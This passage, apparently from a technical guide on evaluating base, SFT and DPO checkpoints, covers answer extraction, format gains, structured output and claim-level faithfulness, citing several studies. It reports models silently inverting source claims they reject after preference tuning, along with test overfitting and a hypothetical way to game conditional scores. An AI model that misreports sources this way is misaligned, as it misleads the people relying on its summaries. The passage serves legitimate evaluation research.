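| Prompting choice | What the score describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text for every model | The effect of swapping one checkpoint for another and changing nothing else | Favours models trained on that layout |
| Best prompt found for each model | What each model can do after someone has worked on its prompt | Depends on equal effort |
| Same worked examples for all, in plain text | How well each model does a task after seeing it done | Gives tuned models an unfamiliar layout |
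| Likelihood of fixed options | Whether the model gives the right option more probability than the wrong ones | Ignores the text a model would write |

Identical prompts work well for comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints, which normally share a template. Most of the difficulty comes from the base model, since hardly anyone would use one in a chat interface unchanged.

Finding the best prompt for each model is fairer to the base model, provided all three get the same amount of work. A reviewer could try the same ten prompts with each model on 50 practice documents, keep the best one for each, and test on different documents. If nobody works on the base model's prompt, training looks more useful than it was. Lyu cites an essay in which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported lower scores for their base models than the official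 ones, partly because of answer format and parsing. A reviewer whose base score is well below the developer's own should look for a fault in the prompt or the extractor before crediting the training.

Evaluators can also train every model on the task before comparing them. In an experiment that Lyu describes, Wang and Heckel (2026) used a round of reinforcement learning to adapt each model, including the base model, to a benchmark's format and kind of question. The gap between the fine-tuned models and their base models then largely disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from familiarity with the task. However, the extra training changes the models' weights, so the comparison is no longer between the checkpoints that a team would use.

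Likelihood scoring avoids generated text altogether. For a question $x$ with options $o_1,\dots,o_k$, the program records the option that the model finds most probable:

$$\hat{o}=\arg\max_{i}\;\log p_\theta(o_i\mid x)$$

Suppose the options are the letters A to D. For the next token, the model gives 4% probability to B, at most 2% to any other letter and 4% to those three combined, and 92% to words such as "The" and "Let". The program records B because it is the most likely of the four letters, even though the model would nearly always start its answer with a word. Format therefore has very little effect on the score. If the options are phrases, each extra token lowers an option's total log-probability, so testers often divide by length to avoid penalizing long options.

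The default MMLU task in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program, scores a model by the likelihood it assigns to each answer choice. Lyu points out that this method can't confuse a change of format with better answers, because it doesn't use generated text. But it also doesn't let the model reason before answering, and it can't assess a summary the model writes. If someone compared the Olmo 3 base and tuned models by subtracting a likelihood score from a score based on generated text, the difference would reflect both the training and the change of scoring method.

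For the bus summaries, a reasonable main test would use the chat template for the two tuned models and plain text with worked examples for the base model. The length limit and sampling settings should be the same for all three. Running the two tuned models on the plain-text prompt as well would show whether the ranking depends on the prompt format. If it does, the reviewer should publish both sets of results.

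### The same outputs scored twice

Even with a fair prompt, the answer extractor can favour one model. Lyu gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B answers, "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The model trained from it ends with `\boxed{B}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around the letter. Both are right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong. Over 500 questions, the measured accuracy gain from training was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored with one that accepted either form.

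Lyu studied seven pairs of models in this way. In each pair, developers had trained the second model directly from the first by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, without SFT or preference tuning. The results show how a change of format can distort a comparison of checkpoints, but the size of the effect could differ for SFT or DPO.

The models answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks under two prompts, only one of which asked for the final answer in a box. Lyu scored the stored outputs with extractors copied from public code, and again with a single "fixed" extractor that treats all models alike. The fixed extractor searches for an answer in a box, after phrases such as "the answer is", or on a line of its own. An output with no readable answer counts as wrong.

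Let $\text{acc}_h$ be accuracy according to a public extractor $h$, and $\text{acc}_f$ accuracy according to the fixed one. The two gains are

$$g_h=\text{acc}_h(\text{RL})-\text{acc}_h(\text{base}),\qquad g_f=\text{acc}_f(\text{RL})-\text{acc}_f(\text{base})$$

The format gain is $g_h-g_f$, the part of the reported gain that disappears when the fixed extractor parses both models' outputs. In the ARC-Challenge example, it is $30.6-9.8=20.8$ points, or 68% of the reported gain.

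The main result covers three multiple-choice tests, MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, all outside the mathematics that the models had trained on. Four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models had clear gains on these tests when scored with the fixed extractor. Across 46 comparisons, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed one, so format gain made up 82% of the reported improvement.

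This is because the base models put their answers in a box less often. Among outputs with a readable answer on these tests, 27% of the base models' had a box, compared with 58% of the trained models'. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, both kinds of model used a box at least 96% of the time, and there was almost no format gain when measured with extractors that only look in boxes.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. To check this, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the right answer or which model had written each one, and a third settled their disagreements. Where the fixed extractor had found a letter, the check gave the same letter 98.6% of the time. The check also found answers in about a tenth of the responses where the extractor had found none, and those answers were right more often for the trained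 models. Using the check's answers, the format share was 77%, but the sample was too small to show whether this really differs from 82%. No person has checked the language models' readings, but finding a stated letter is much easier than judging a summary.

The choice of extractor made a large difference. These are the gains that five extractors found in the same 1,000 ARC-Challenge outputs, 500 from each model:

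| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | box, then stated answers | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even a 9.8-point gap probably overstates the trained model's advantage. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs but in only 7 of the trained model's. Most of the 56 did state an answer, often by writing out the whole option on its own line. On a sample of 80 questions, the readers found both models right 90% of the time.

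The 82% figure doesn't apply to every model. Lyu also tested a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B, against a version of it trained with a different recipe, DAPO. For this pair, only 2% of the reported gain was format gain, with a 95% interval from −19% to 20%. When asked for a box, the base model used one in 99% of its outputs, compared with 42% for the base models in the four smaller pairs. When the prompt didn't ask for a box, the DAPO model used one only 15% of the time. This pair differs from the others in its size, its recipe and the lab that trained it, so we can't tell which of these matters. The result is consistent with format gain arising only when the two models put their answers in different places, which a reviewer can check directly.

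The format share also depends on the prompt. For one pair on MMLU, it was 88% and 86% under the two main prompts but only 31% in a pilot with a different system message. In the pilot, the base model gave no readable answer 45% of the time. Where answers were readable, the two models had almost the same accuracy, 55.8% and 56.7%, so most of the gain came from giving a readable answer at all. Lyu doesn't count this as format gain, but it isn't better knowledge of the subject either.

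The 82% figure can't be used to correct published scores, because the four pairs come from one family of releases and Lyu generated the outputs with new prompts. The same problem could still affect many published scores. Lyu surveyed 18 recent model releases, which reported 17 results on multiple-choice tests outside the training domain. At least 13 of those results came from answers extracted from generated text.

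### Training on format alone

Rewarding a model for format alone can raise its mathematics score. In a 2025 experiment that Lyu cites, Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any output with a boxed answer, right or wrong. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* that training a smaller Qwen mathematics model on a single problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. They attribute much of the gain from full training sets to the model correcting its output format, though some single problems produced gains beyond format correction.

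The effect seems much smaller once a model can follow instructions. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained six instruction-tuned models on a format reward alone, and the models' MATH-500 scores rose by 0.3 to 3.9 points. There is therefore probably more room for format gains between the base model and SFT than between SFT and DPO. This is only suggestive, because the experiments used different models and settings. A format reward might also change how a model works through a problem, so rescoring stored outputs is a cleaner test.

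A score well below chance often means that the extractor is missing answers. The results of Prabhudesai and colleagues also include an example of this on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where random guessing would score about 25%. Two of the models started at 17.9% and 20.6%, and the format reward alone raised them to 24.0% and 28.2%.

### Strict, lenient and conditional scoring

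Suppose a reviewer gives a base model and an SFT model the same 100 questions and asks for answers in JSON, a layout of named fields that a program can read. Of the base model's outputs, 50 parse as JSON, and 45 of those have the right answer. Another 40 don't parse but state the right answer in ordinary prose. Of the SFT model's outputs, 98 parse, and 80 of those have the right answer. The two that don't parse are wrong.

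| Scoring rule | Base | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: right and parsed, out of all 100 | 45% | 80% |
| Lenient: right in any form, out of all 100 | 85% | 80% |
| Conditional: right, out of parsed outputs only | 90% | 82% |

The strict score measures how often a program that needs JSON would receive the right answer. A team that wants to put a model straight into such a program should use this score, and should choose SFT here. The lenient score measures how often the model reaches the right answer in any format. It provides no evidence that SFT improved the answers, and SFT may have made them slightly worse (with 100 questions, a five-point gap is only about one standard error). The reported gain is 35 points and the lenient gain is −5, so the format gain is 40 points, or 114% of the reported gain. Lyu found shares above 100% in six of the 46 comparisons, also because the lenient score fell.

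Lenient scoring shows that forty of the base model's answers are right but in the wrong form. A better extractor, or a second request to convert the prose to JSON, might recover most of them without any training.

The conditional score is the share of parsed answers that are right. It can help a team that discards broken outputs and wants to know how far to trust the rest. But it is a poor way to compare models, because each model is scored on a different set of questions. The base model scores 45 out of 50, and the 50 questions where it failed to produce JSON are left out.

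The 50 questions where the base model's output failed to parse are probably harder than average. A difficult question tends to lead to a longer answer, with more chances to lose the format or run out of tokens. The base model's results fit this, since it was right on 90% of the questions where its output parsed and 80% of the rest. If the SFT model got 47 of the 50 questions in the first group right and 33 in the second, it would score 94% on the first group, against the base model's 90%. The conditional scores would still put the base model eight points ahead, but only because the SFT model's score also includes the harder questions. A model could even raise its conditional score by writing broken JSON whenever its confidence was low.

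Lyu therefore counts answers that the extractor can't read as wrong, but this can also mislead. In a pilot with a Llama model on 100 questions, the fixed extractor could read 80 of the base model's outputs but only 53 of the trained model's. When unread answers counted as wrong, training seemed to lower accuracy by 19 points. Among the outputs the extractor could read, the trained model was slightly ahead, at 75.5% to 73.8%. Neither comparison shows which model gave better answers, so when extraction rates differ this much, someone has to read the outputs that the extractor missed.

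A lenient extractor can also find answers that aren't there. In another of Lyu's pilots, a permissive one found an answer in 10.0% of the base model's outputs and 4.2% of the trained model's, although those outputs stated none. The Open-Reasoner-Zero extractor returns the whole response if it finds no boxed answer. Lyu's scoring then compared the first character with the answer key, so a response that began with the word "Answer" counted as choosing option A.

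Strict and lenient scores are most useful when a reviewer tracks both across training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, further on mathematics. They also measured how often the model put its answer inside the required tags. After a short run, tag use had risen from 9% to 53% and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, while lenient accuracy had changed much less. Over another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, because the model now used the tags 98% of the time. The early improvement was mostly in format, and the later training added some better answers, a difference that strict accuracy alone would not have shown.

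### Valid output with wrong values

A model can also follow the format perfectly and get the content wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into JSON. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of each value. Value accuracy is the share of values in the correct record that the model reproduced exactly, and an output that breaks the schema scores zero.

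These are four of the results on the 5,000 text records. The last column shows accuracy among valid outputs, which is value accuracy divided by the share of valid outputs.

| Model | Valid JSON that fits the schema | Value accuracy | Value accuracy among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.8% | 84.4% |
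| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 80.8% |

GLM-4.7 had the best value accuracy of the 21 models but still got 17% of the values wrong or left them out. GPT-5.4 almost always produced valid JSON, but only 49% of its records were correct in every field. The last column, which scores only valid outputs, shows how much conditional scoring can change a comparison. GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-OSS-20B in value accuracy shrinks from 13 points to less than two, and Gemma-4-31B moves ahead of GPT-5.4.

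Some errors are only differences in wording or order, such as writing "United States" where the answer key has "American", or listing the right items in a different order, but they still get no credit. Other errors change the facts. In one meeting transcript, a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote 25 to 35, which no format check can catch. The gap between format and content was larger for other kinds of source, where the highest value accuracy was 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

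Fine-tuning can improve form and content by different amounts. Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to extract data from web pages by imitating outputs from GPT-5-nano, a larger model. In their results table, the column "Qwen3 1.7B" is the model before fine-tuning and "Ours" is the same model afterwards:

| Measure | Before ("Qwen3 1.7B") | After ("Ours") |
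|---|---|---|
| Output parses as JSON | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Output fits the schema | 79.5% | 91.7% |
| Right field names ($F_1$, out of 100) | 73.4 | 88.7 |
| Similarity of values (out of 100) | 27.4 | 46.2 |

Fine-tuning had no apparent effect on whether the output parsed, but the other three measures all improved, so a reviewer who checked only parsing would miss this. The last two measures compare the model's output with GPT-5-nano's, so they show how well it imitates that model, not whether it is correct. Some test examples also overlap with the training data.

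The imitation scores measure how closely a model matches GPT-5-nano's outputs, which weren't reliable. Brach and colleagues had people check 100 of these outputs against the web pages. All 100 fitted the schema, because the team had already discarded any that didn't, but the checkers changed 272 of the 858 values, or 32%. Against the corrected records, the fine-tuned model scored 45 out of 100 for similarity of values and GPT-5-nano scored 64. The team didn't report a score for the original small model on these records, so it isn't clear how much fine-tuning improved its accuracy.

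IFEval, which covers many kinds of format instruction, has its own strict and loose scores. The loose score also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes bold markers or an opening line such as "Sure, here is the summary." A large gap between the two scores suggests that answers are failing the strict check because of harmless extras, not because the model failed to follow the instruction. IFBench is a newer test with different constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who developed it, found that models overfit existing tests, as Singh and colleagues note. If a checkpoint improves on IFEval but not on IFBench, it may have learned particular constraints instead of a general skill. An answer containing invented facts can pass either test, so both belong in the format column of a comparison.

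### When a format request changes the answer

One way to remove differences in format is to force every model to produce valid output. In constrained decoding, a program blocks any token that would break the required format, so each next token $y_t$ has probability

$$p_{\text{constrained}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,y_t\text{ is allowed}\,]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the output so far. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to starting with "The", 30% to an opening brace and 10% to other words. If only the brace is allowed, its probability becomes 100%.

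In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how format requirements affect accuracy. They asked six open models to answer mathematics, science and logic problems in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and counted a right answer even if its format was broken.

| Condition | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
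| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Constrained decoding raised validity by more than 36 points, but accuracy fell slightly. Asking for a format in the prompt had already caused most of the accuracy loss. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model does worse when it has to reason and produce the right structure in the same output. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss.

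Format requirements reduce accuracy more in some models than in others. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 67.7% with no format request, 64.2% with a request and 61.0% with enforcement. Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But when the program enforced XML on mathematics problems, the accuracy of one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, fell by 59 points because it returned valid XML with placeholders in the answer field, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

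Lee and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so the effect of a format request on a base model is unknown. But if the request harms one checkpoint more than another, even a lenient score won't separate that harm from the quality of the answers. A reviewer can test for this by asking some of the questions without a format request.

The extractor can also make the loss of accuracy from a format request look larger than it is. When Lee and colleagues scored the mathematics problems with fixed rules, a format request seemed to lower accuracy by 10.1 points. But the rules rejected some correct answers, such as "864" where the key was "864 in²", and did so more often when the answer was in a structured format. When a judge model compared each answer with the key instead, the loss was 6.6 points.

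### What to store and report

Most of these problems are cheap to find if the reviewer keeps the raw outputs. Generating the answers takes most of the computing time, while running another extractor over stored text takes very little. For each output, the record should include:

- the exact prompt, with any template applied
- the full text before any trimming, and whether the model stopped or hit the length limit
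- the result from a strict extractor that accepts only the requested form
- the result from a lenient extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere

The reviewer should score every model with the same two answer extractors and count a missing answer as wrong. The report should name the extractors and state how often each one finds an answer. Lyu suggests measuring this rate on the base model first, which a developer can do before any training begins. Where the extractors disagree, someone should read a sample of outputs from each model.

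Validity and content then go in separate columns. In the 100-question example, the base model gives valid output for 50% of questions and the right answer for 85%, while the SFT model scores 98% and 80%. The table can also include the strict scores, 45% for the base model and 80% for the SFT model, for a team that needs outputs to be both valid and right.

Summaries have no single answer to extract, but the same approach works. For the bus report, a strict check could require exactly three lines that start with a bullet, and a lenient one could accept any three separate points. The faithfulness check should cover all the summaries, including those that fail both format checks. If it covered only the summaries with three bullets, the base model's score would come from the few it happened to format correctly.

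## Measuring faithfulness at each training stage

Faithfulness takes more work to check than format, because a person or a program has to compare every claim in a summary with the source. The checking procedure has to be the same for all three models, or a difference caused by checking one more strictly will look like an effect of its training.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The usual procedure starts by splitting each answer into claims, short statements that a checker can understand without seeing the rest of the answer. For example, "It will review the fare in September" becomes "The council will review the fare in September". The checker then marks each claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it or absent from it. The checker can be a person, an entailment model or a judge model. A reviewer who uses a judge model also has to estimate that model's errors.

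Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, a study of summaries by small language models, used GPT-4o for both steps and calculated the share of claims with support:

$$F=\frac{\text{supported claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

This score depends only on what the answer includes. To measure what it leaves out, the reviewer has to list the points in the source that a good summary should contain, then count how many the answer reports correctly. The bus report has five such points: the rise in passengers, the fare cut, the Sunday service, the survey and the September review.

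| Answer | Claims with support | Source points covered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's summary | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT model's summary | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Preference-tuned model's summary | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| "The council will review the fare in September." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| The whole report, copied out | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The one-sentence answer gets a perfect support score but is nearly useless. Lakara and colleagues also found that shorter summaries tended to score higher on faithfulness, so they averaged $F$ with a judge model's completeness score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average penalises very short answers, but it also lets a more complete summary make up for an invented claim. A summary with all five points and the unsupported congestion claim would have a support share of 5/6 and full coverage, for an average of 0.92, while an accurate summary of four of the five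 points would average 0.90. Reporting the two scores side by side is safer.

Neither measure detects when an answer copies the source. Only a word limit, or a count of how much of the answer matches the source word for word, will catch this. Base models sometimes repeat their prompts, so a reviewer could easily encounter the problem.

The share of supported claims also depends on how an answer is split. "Up 18% from 350 to 412" could count as one claim or three, and counting it as three supported claims would raise that share in an answer that also contains an unsupported claim. All the models' answers therefore need to go through the same splitter.

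The share of supported claims can also stay constant while the share of fully faithful answers falls. Suppose 97% of a model's claims are supported and errors are independent. An answer with five claims then has a $0.97^5 \approx 86\%$ chance of containing no errors, while an answer with twelve claims has a $0.97^{12} \approx 69\%$ chance. If preference tuning makes answers longer, more of them will contain an error even if each claim is as reliable as before. Reporting the average number of claims per answer makes this easy to spot.

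Omissions and inversions need separate counts. If a summary says 45% of passengers used to drive but doesn't mention the survey, it loses the reason for caution. An average over source points counts that the same as leaving out a detail such as the September review. An inversion reverses what the source says, as in "The council raised the fare from £1.50 to £2.00." An overlap measure will score it highly because it keeps nearly all the source's words. In a five-claim summary, it lowers support by 20 points, the same as a harmless addition. Inversions are also easy to miss when the source is wrong about the world, because a judge model might accept the reversed claim based on its training data rather than the source.

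### Why form can improve without faithfulness

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 example summaries, each with three bullets. The model can lower its loss on every example by learning the three-bullet pattern. A particular fare or date may occur only once, and learning it doesn't help with other examples, but the general skill of taking the right value from the source would. SFT can strengthen that skill if the examples are faithful, but the model probably has much of it already, and the improvement is harder to see than the sudden appearance of bullets.

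Some example answers also assert things that are neither in the prompt nor in what the model learned during pretraining. Imitating these answers teaches the model to make specific claims without grounds. Lin and colleagues made this argument in 2024 when they introduced FLAME, an early method for making fine-tuned models more factual. They also argued that ordinary preference rewards encourage false claims by favouring long, detailed answers. FLAME needed several training stages and separate rewards for factuality and following instructions, and later methods have tried to get the same effect more simply.

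In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) found in one comparison that SFT improved the wording of answers but not their truth. They tested Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After SFT, the overlap between the model's answers and truthful reference answers rose from 0.315 to 0.363 on a version of ROUGE, but its accuracy at picking the one true option fell from 50.0% to 37.1%. SFT on answers chosen for being factually correct raised the overlap further, to 0.383, but accuracy was only 39.3%. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so these results show the effect of additional SFT. TruthfulQA also measures truth without giving the model a source text.

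In preference tuning, the label covers the whole answer, so the model learns whatever best separates preferred answers from rejected ones. Take 100 invented pairs in which one answer is longer than the other and exactly one contains an unsupported claim:

| | Faithful answer preferred | Unfaithful answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred | 40 | 40 |
| Shorter answer preferred | 15 | 5 |

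The preferred answer is the longer one in 80 pairs and the faithful one in 55. The Bradley-Terry model, which DPO relies on, turns these counts into rewards. Let $a$ be the reward for being longer and $b$ the reward for being faithful. In 45 pairs the longer answer is also the faithful one, and the labellers chose it 40 times and rejected it 5 times. In the other 55 pairs the longer answer is unfaithful, and they chose it 40 times and rejected it 15 times. This gives

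$$a+b=\log\tfrac{40}{5}=2.08,\qquad a-b=\log\tfrac{40}{15}=0.98$$

so $a=1.53$ and $b=0.55$. The labellers did value faithfulness, but length is worth nearly three times as much. When a model can gain length by adding a claim that the source doesn't support, these rewards favour the addition.

The actual result depends on what else differs between the answers and how easily the model can change each of those features. But anyone with access to the preference data can make the same count on a hundred real pairs before running any models.

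### The same document with a different claim

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness on documents that conflict with a model's prior knowledge. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair differ only in one claim, presented as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The claim agrees with models' prior knowledge in the confirming version (for example, that infants should sleep on their backs) and contradicts it in the opposing version (that infants should sleep on their stomachs). The documents average 264 words and read like institutional reports, so they lack obvious signs of poor quality that could lead a model to reject them.

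Each model had to summarise each document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, and a model could add a separate note that the claim might be wrong. The main measure is

$$\text{FaithGap}=\text{FaithRate}(\text{confirming})-\text{FaithRate}(\text{opposing})$$

where FaithRate is the percentage of summaries that count as faithful. A gap of zero means that the model reports claims equally well whether or not it agrees with them. "Final" in the table is the checkpoint after reinforcement learning.

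| Model | Stage | Confirming | Opposing | FaithGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | 95.9 | 89.6 | 6.3 |
| | DPO | 96.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| | Final | 96.4 | 73.2 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | SFT | 97.1 | 92.9 | 4.2 |
| | DPO | 96.7 | 65.5 | 31.2 |
| | Final | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | SFT | 99.3 | 94.3 | 5.0 |
| | DPO | 98.1 | 86.8 | 11.3 |
| | Final | 98.4 | 86.8 | 11.6 |

The gap grew sharply at DPO in all three, and reinforcement learning did little to close it. For the larger Olmo 3 32B, the gap rose from 12.3 to 24.7 with DPO, then fell to 21.0 with reinforcement learning. On confirming documents alone, the 8B Tülu model would have seemed to improve slightly with DPO, from 95.9% to 96.2%. Most faithfulness tests use uncontroversial sources like these, so they would miss the growth in the gap.

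Because the documents come in pairs, the gap can be traced to individual cases. Of the 940 pairs, the 70B DPO checkpoint was faithful only to the confirming version in 318 and only to the opposing version in 25, which gives a gap of $(318-25)/940$, or 31.2%.

Zahraei and colleagues also sorted the unfaithful summaries by type. A model can soften a claim ("the study suggests"), label it false, add a correction, refuse the task, or treat the document as fiction. It can also report the opposite of the document's claim with no sign of the change, which they call silent inversion. The safety group has 386 pairs, on medical and scientific misinformation and on stereotypes. On the opposing documents in this group, the 70B Tülu model's rate of silent inversion rose from 6.2% after SFT to 46.9% after DPO, and the 8B model's rose from 10.1% to 37.8%. Softened claims in the 70B model rose only from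 2.3% to 4.9%.

An inverted summary of the infant-sleep document gives the reader correct advice but misreports the document. For a parent this may be harmless or even useful, but someone screening health leaflets for dangerous advice would wrongly approve this one. The inverted summary would score higher on factuality than a faithful one, so on this material factuality can rise because faithfulness has fallen.

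A judge model, Qwen2.5 32B, assigned the labels. Five people also each labelled the same sample of 100 summaries, and in all 100 cases the majority agreed with the judge on whether the summary was faithful. The sample is small, but a one-sentence summary with one known claim is close to the easiest case for checking faithfulness.

### How much of the gap comes from DPO

SFT produced part of the gap. When Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models from the Llama 3.1 8B base with the Tülu 3 data, the gap was 9.7 points after SFT and 21.8 after DPO. SFT therefore accounts for 44% of the final gap, assuming the base model had none. The main experiment doesn't test this assumption, because none of its 22 checkpoints is a base model.

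They did include a base model in a different kind of test, which doesn't require it to write a summary at all. They sampled 128 summaries per document from the final Olmo 3 7B Instruct model and labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful. Then they scored the same summaries under every checkpoint $t$, from the base model onwards:

$$g_t(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log P_t(y\mid x)-\log P_t(y)\Big]$$

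Here $x$ is the prompt, including the document, $y$ is a summary and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The score is how much the prompt raises the summary's log-probability, per token. The result is the share of faithful–unfaithful pairs in which the faithful summary scores higher, so 50% would mean no preference.

Every checkpoint preferred the faithful summaries overall. For documents in the safety group, this preference weakened at DPO and ended below the base model's. For facts and mathematics, and for contested questions with no settled answer, it fell little at DPO and ended above the base model's. On this evidence, training damaged faithfulness only on sensitive content. A reviewer can use the same method whenever a base model's own summaries are too badly formed to grade, although the scored summaries then come from a different checkpoint.

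The Tülu models fit this pattern less well. In the 70B version, DPO raised the FaithGap on safety documents from 7.5 to 63.4 points, but it also raised the gap on facts and mathematics from 5.7 to 21.0. Only the gap on contested questions stayed near zero. When a document states that the integral of $x^3$ is $x^4+C$, for example, the DPO checkpoint is more likely than the SFT checkpoint to correct or otherwise change the claim.

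Removing safety examples from the training data only reduced the overall gap from 21.8 to 20.2. Faithfulness on safety documents improved by 7.5 points at the DPO stage, but it got slightly worse on facts and mathematics. Safety training seems to explain part of the problem on sensitive content but little of the overall gap.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the cause is the preference data, in which faithful summaries of objectionable sources are treated as the worse answers. They don't claim that DPO itself is the cause. Another preference-tuning method could learn the same thing from the same pairs, and the researchers didn't train one for comparison. When they tested the Tülu 3 reward model on answers written from fixed templates, it scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety content. With real model outputs on safety content, the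 results were less favorable to faithfulness. One comparison found no significant difference in scores. In another, which used outputs from successive steps of DPO training, the unfaithful answers scored higher at every step, and the difference was significant at all eight steps for Olmo 3 7B and at four of ten for Tülu 3 8B. Real unfaithful answers are often fluent corrections, so the reward model may be responding to the quality of the writing. The reward signal for faithfulness is therefore weaker on safety content, where the models do worst, and it may sometimes favor unfaithful answers.

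The best evidence that the preference pairs matter comes from a run that changed them but kept the same algorithm. The team reran DPO from the 8B Tülu SFT checkpoint, using faithful summaries of opposing documents as the preferred answers. The gap was 10.7 points, about half the original 21.6.

The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. The figures so far are for a prompt that began with "You are a helpful assistant." Without that line, silent inversions on the 70B model's safety documents rose from 3.9% to 27.2% at DPO, a large increase but much smaller than with the line. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the summary, the SFT checkpoint's gap was already 15.3 points, and DPO raised it to 26.1. With reasoning and no opening line, the two checkpoints were nearly equal, at 17.6 and 17.4.

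Telling a model to report only what the document states doesn't reliably make it more faithful. The instruction raised the final 70B model's faithfulness on opposing documents from 65.2% to 78.5% but lowered the final 8B model's from 73.2% to 68.0%. Google's Gemma 3 12B also got worse. Without the instruction, it had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which the instruction ruled out.

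Finally, the test documents are artificial. When asked directly to summarise 328 real health-misinformation posts from Reddit, seven models were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of them. But silent inversion almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses. Most unfaithful summaries softened the claim instead. The posts are much shorter than the test documents and sound less authoritative. The 46.9% rate therefore applies to confident, official-sounding documents whose claims the model rejects, and a team whose users summarise meeting notes has no reason to expect a similar rate.

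### Cases where preference tuning helped

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained one SFT model from LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and applied several preference-tuning methods to it. They report that DPO and KTO gave the highest factual accuracy. (KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.)

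The accuracy figures are the share of prompts on which a judge model rated the answer at least as factual as a reference answer. These are the results at a low sampling temperature, a setting that makes outputs less random, together with the results on summaries:

| Test | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, 805 open-ended requests | 62.0 | 63.4 | 65.8 |
| Sequential instructions, 533 requests with several steps | 75.8 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
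| Summaries of 1,311 Reddit posts | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.9 |

DPO's lead over SFT on AlpacaEval is smaller than the standard error of either score (about 1.7 points). Its lead on sequential instructions is more convincing. However, Janiak and colleagues define factuality on these tests as the accuracy and completeness of the response, which favors longer answers, and their DPO model wrote longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the judge rated the DPO model's answers at least as concise as the reference on 32% of prompts, compared with 53% for the SFT model.

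In this experiment, only the summaries test faithfulness to a source. The team scored them with a classifier trained to detect unsupported claims instead of using the judge, and the three models tied. The comparison therefore supports a gain in judged factuality on some requests, with no change in faithfulness. It also does not show the losses reported in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, as expected if few of the Reddit posts contain claims that a model would reject.

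*TrueBrief* found a real gain in faithfulness, at least for small models. Lakara and colleagues built their preference pairs for this purpose. They took a good summary as the preferred answer and damaged a copy of it to make the rejected one, first replacing names and figures with false ones, then paraphrasing some sentences and adding unsupported information. The two answers stay close in style, so the main thing left for the model to learn is faithfulness. These are the shares of claims with support for four sizes of Qwen2.5:

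| Model size (parameters) | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
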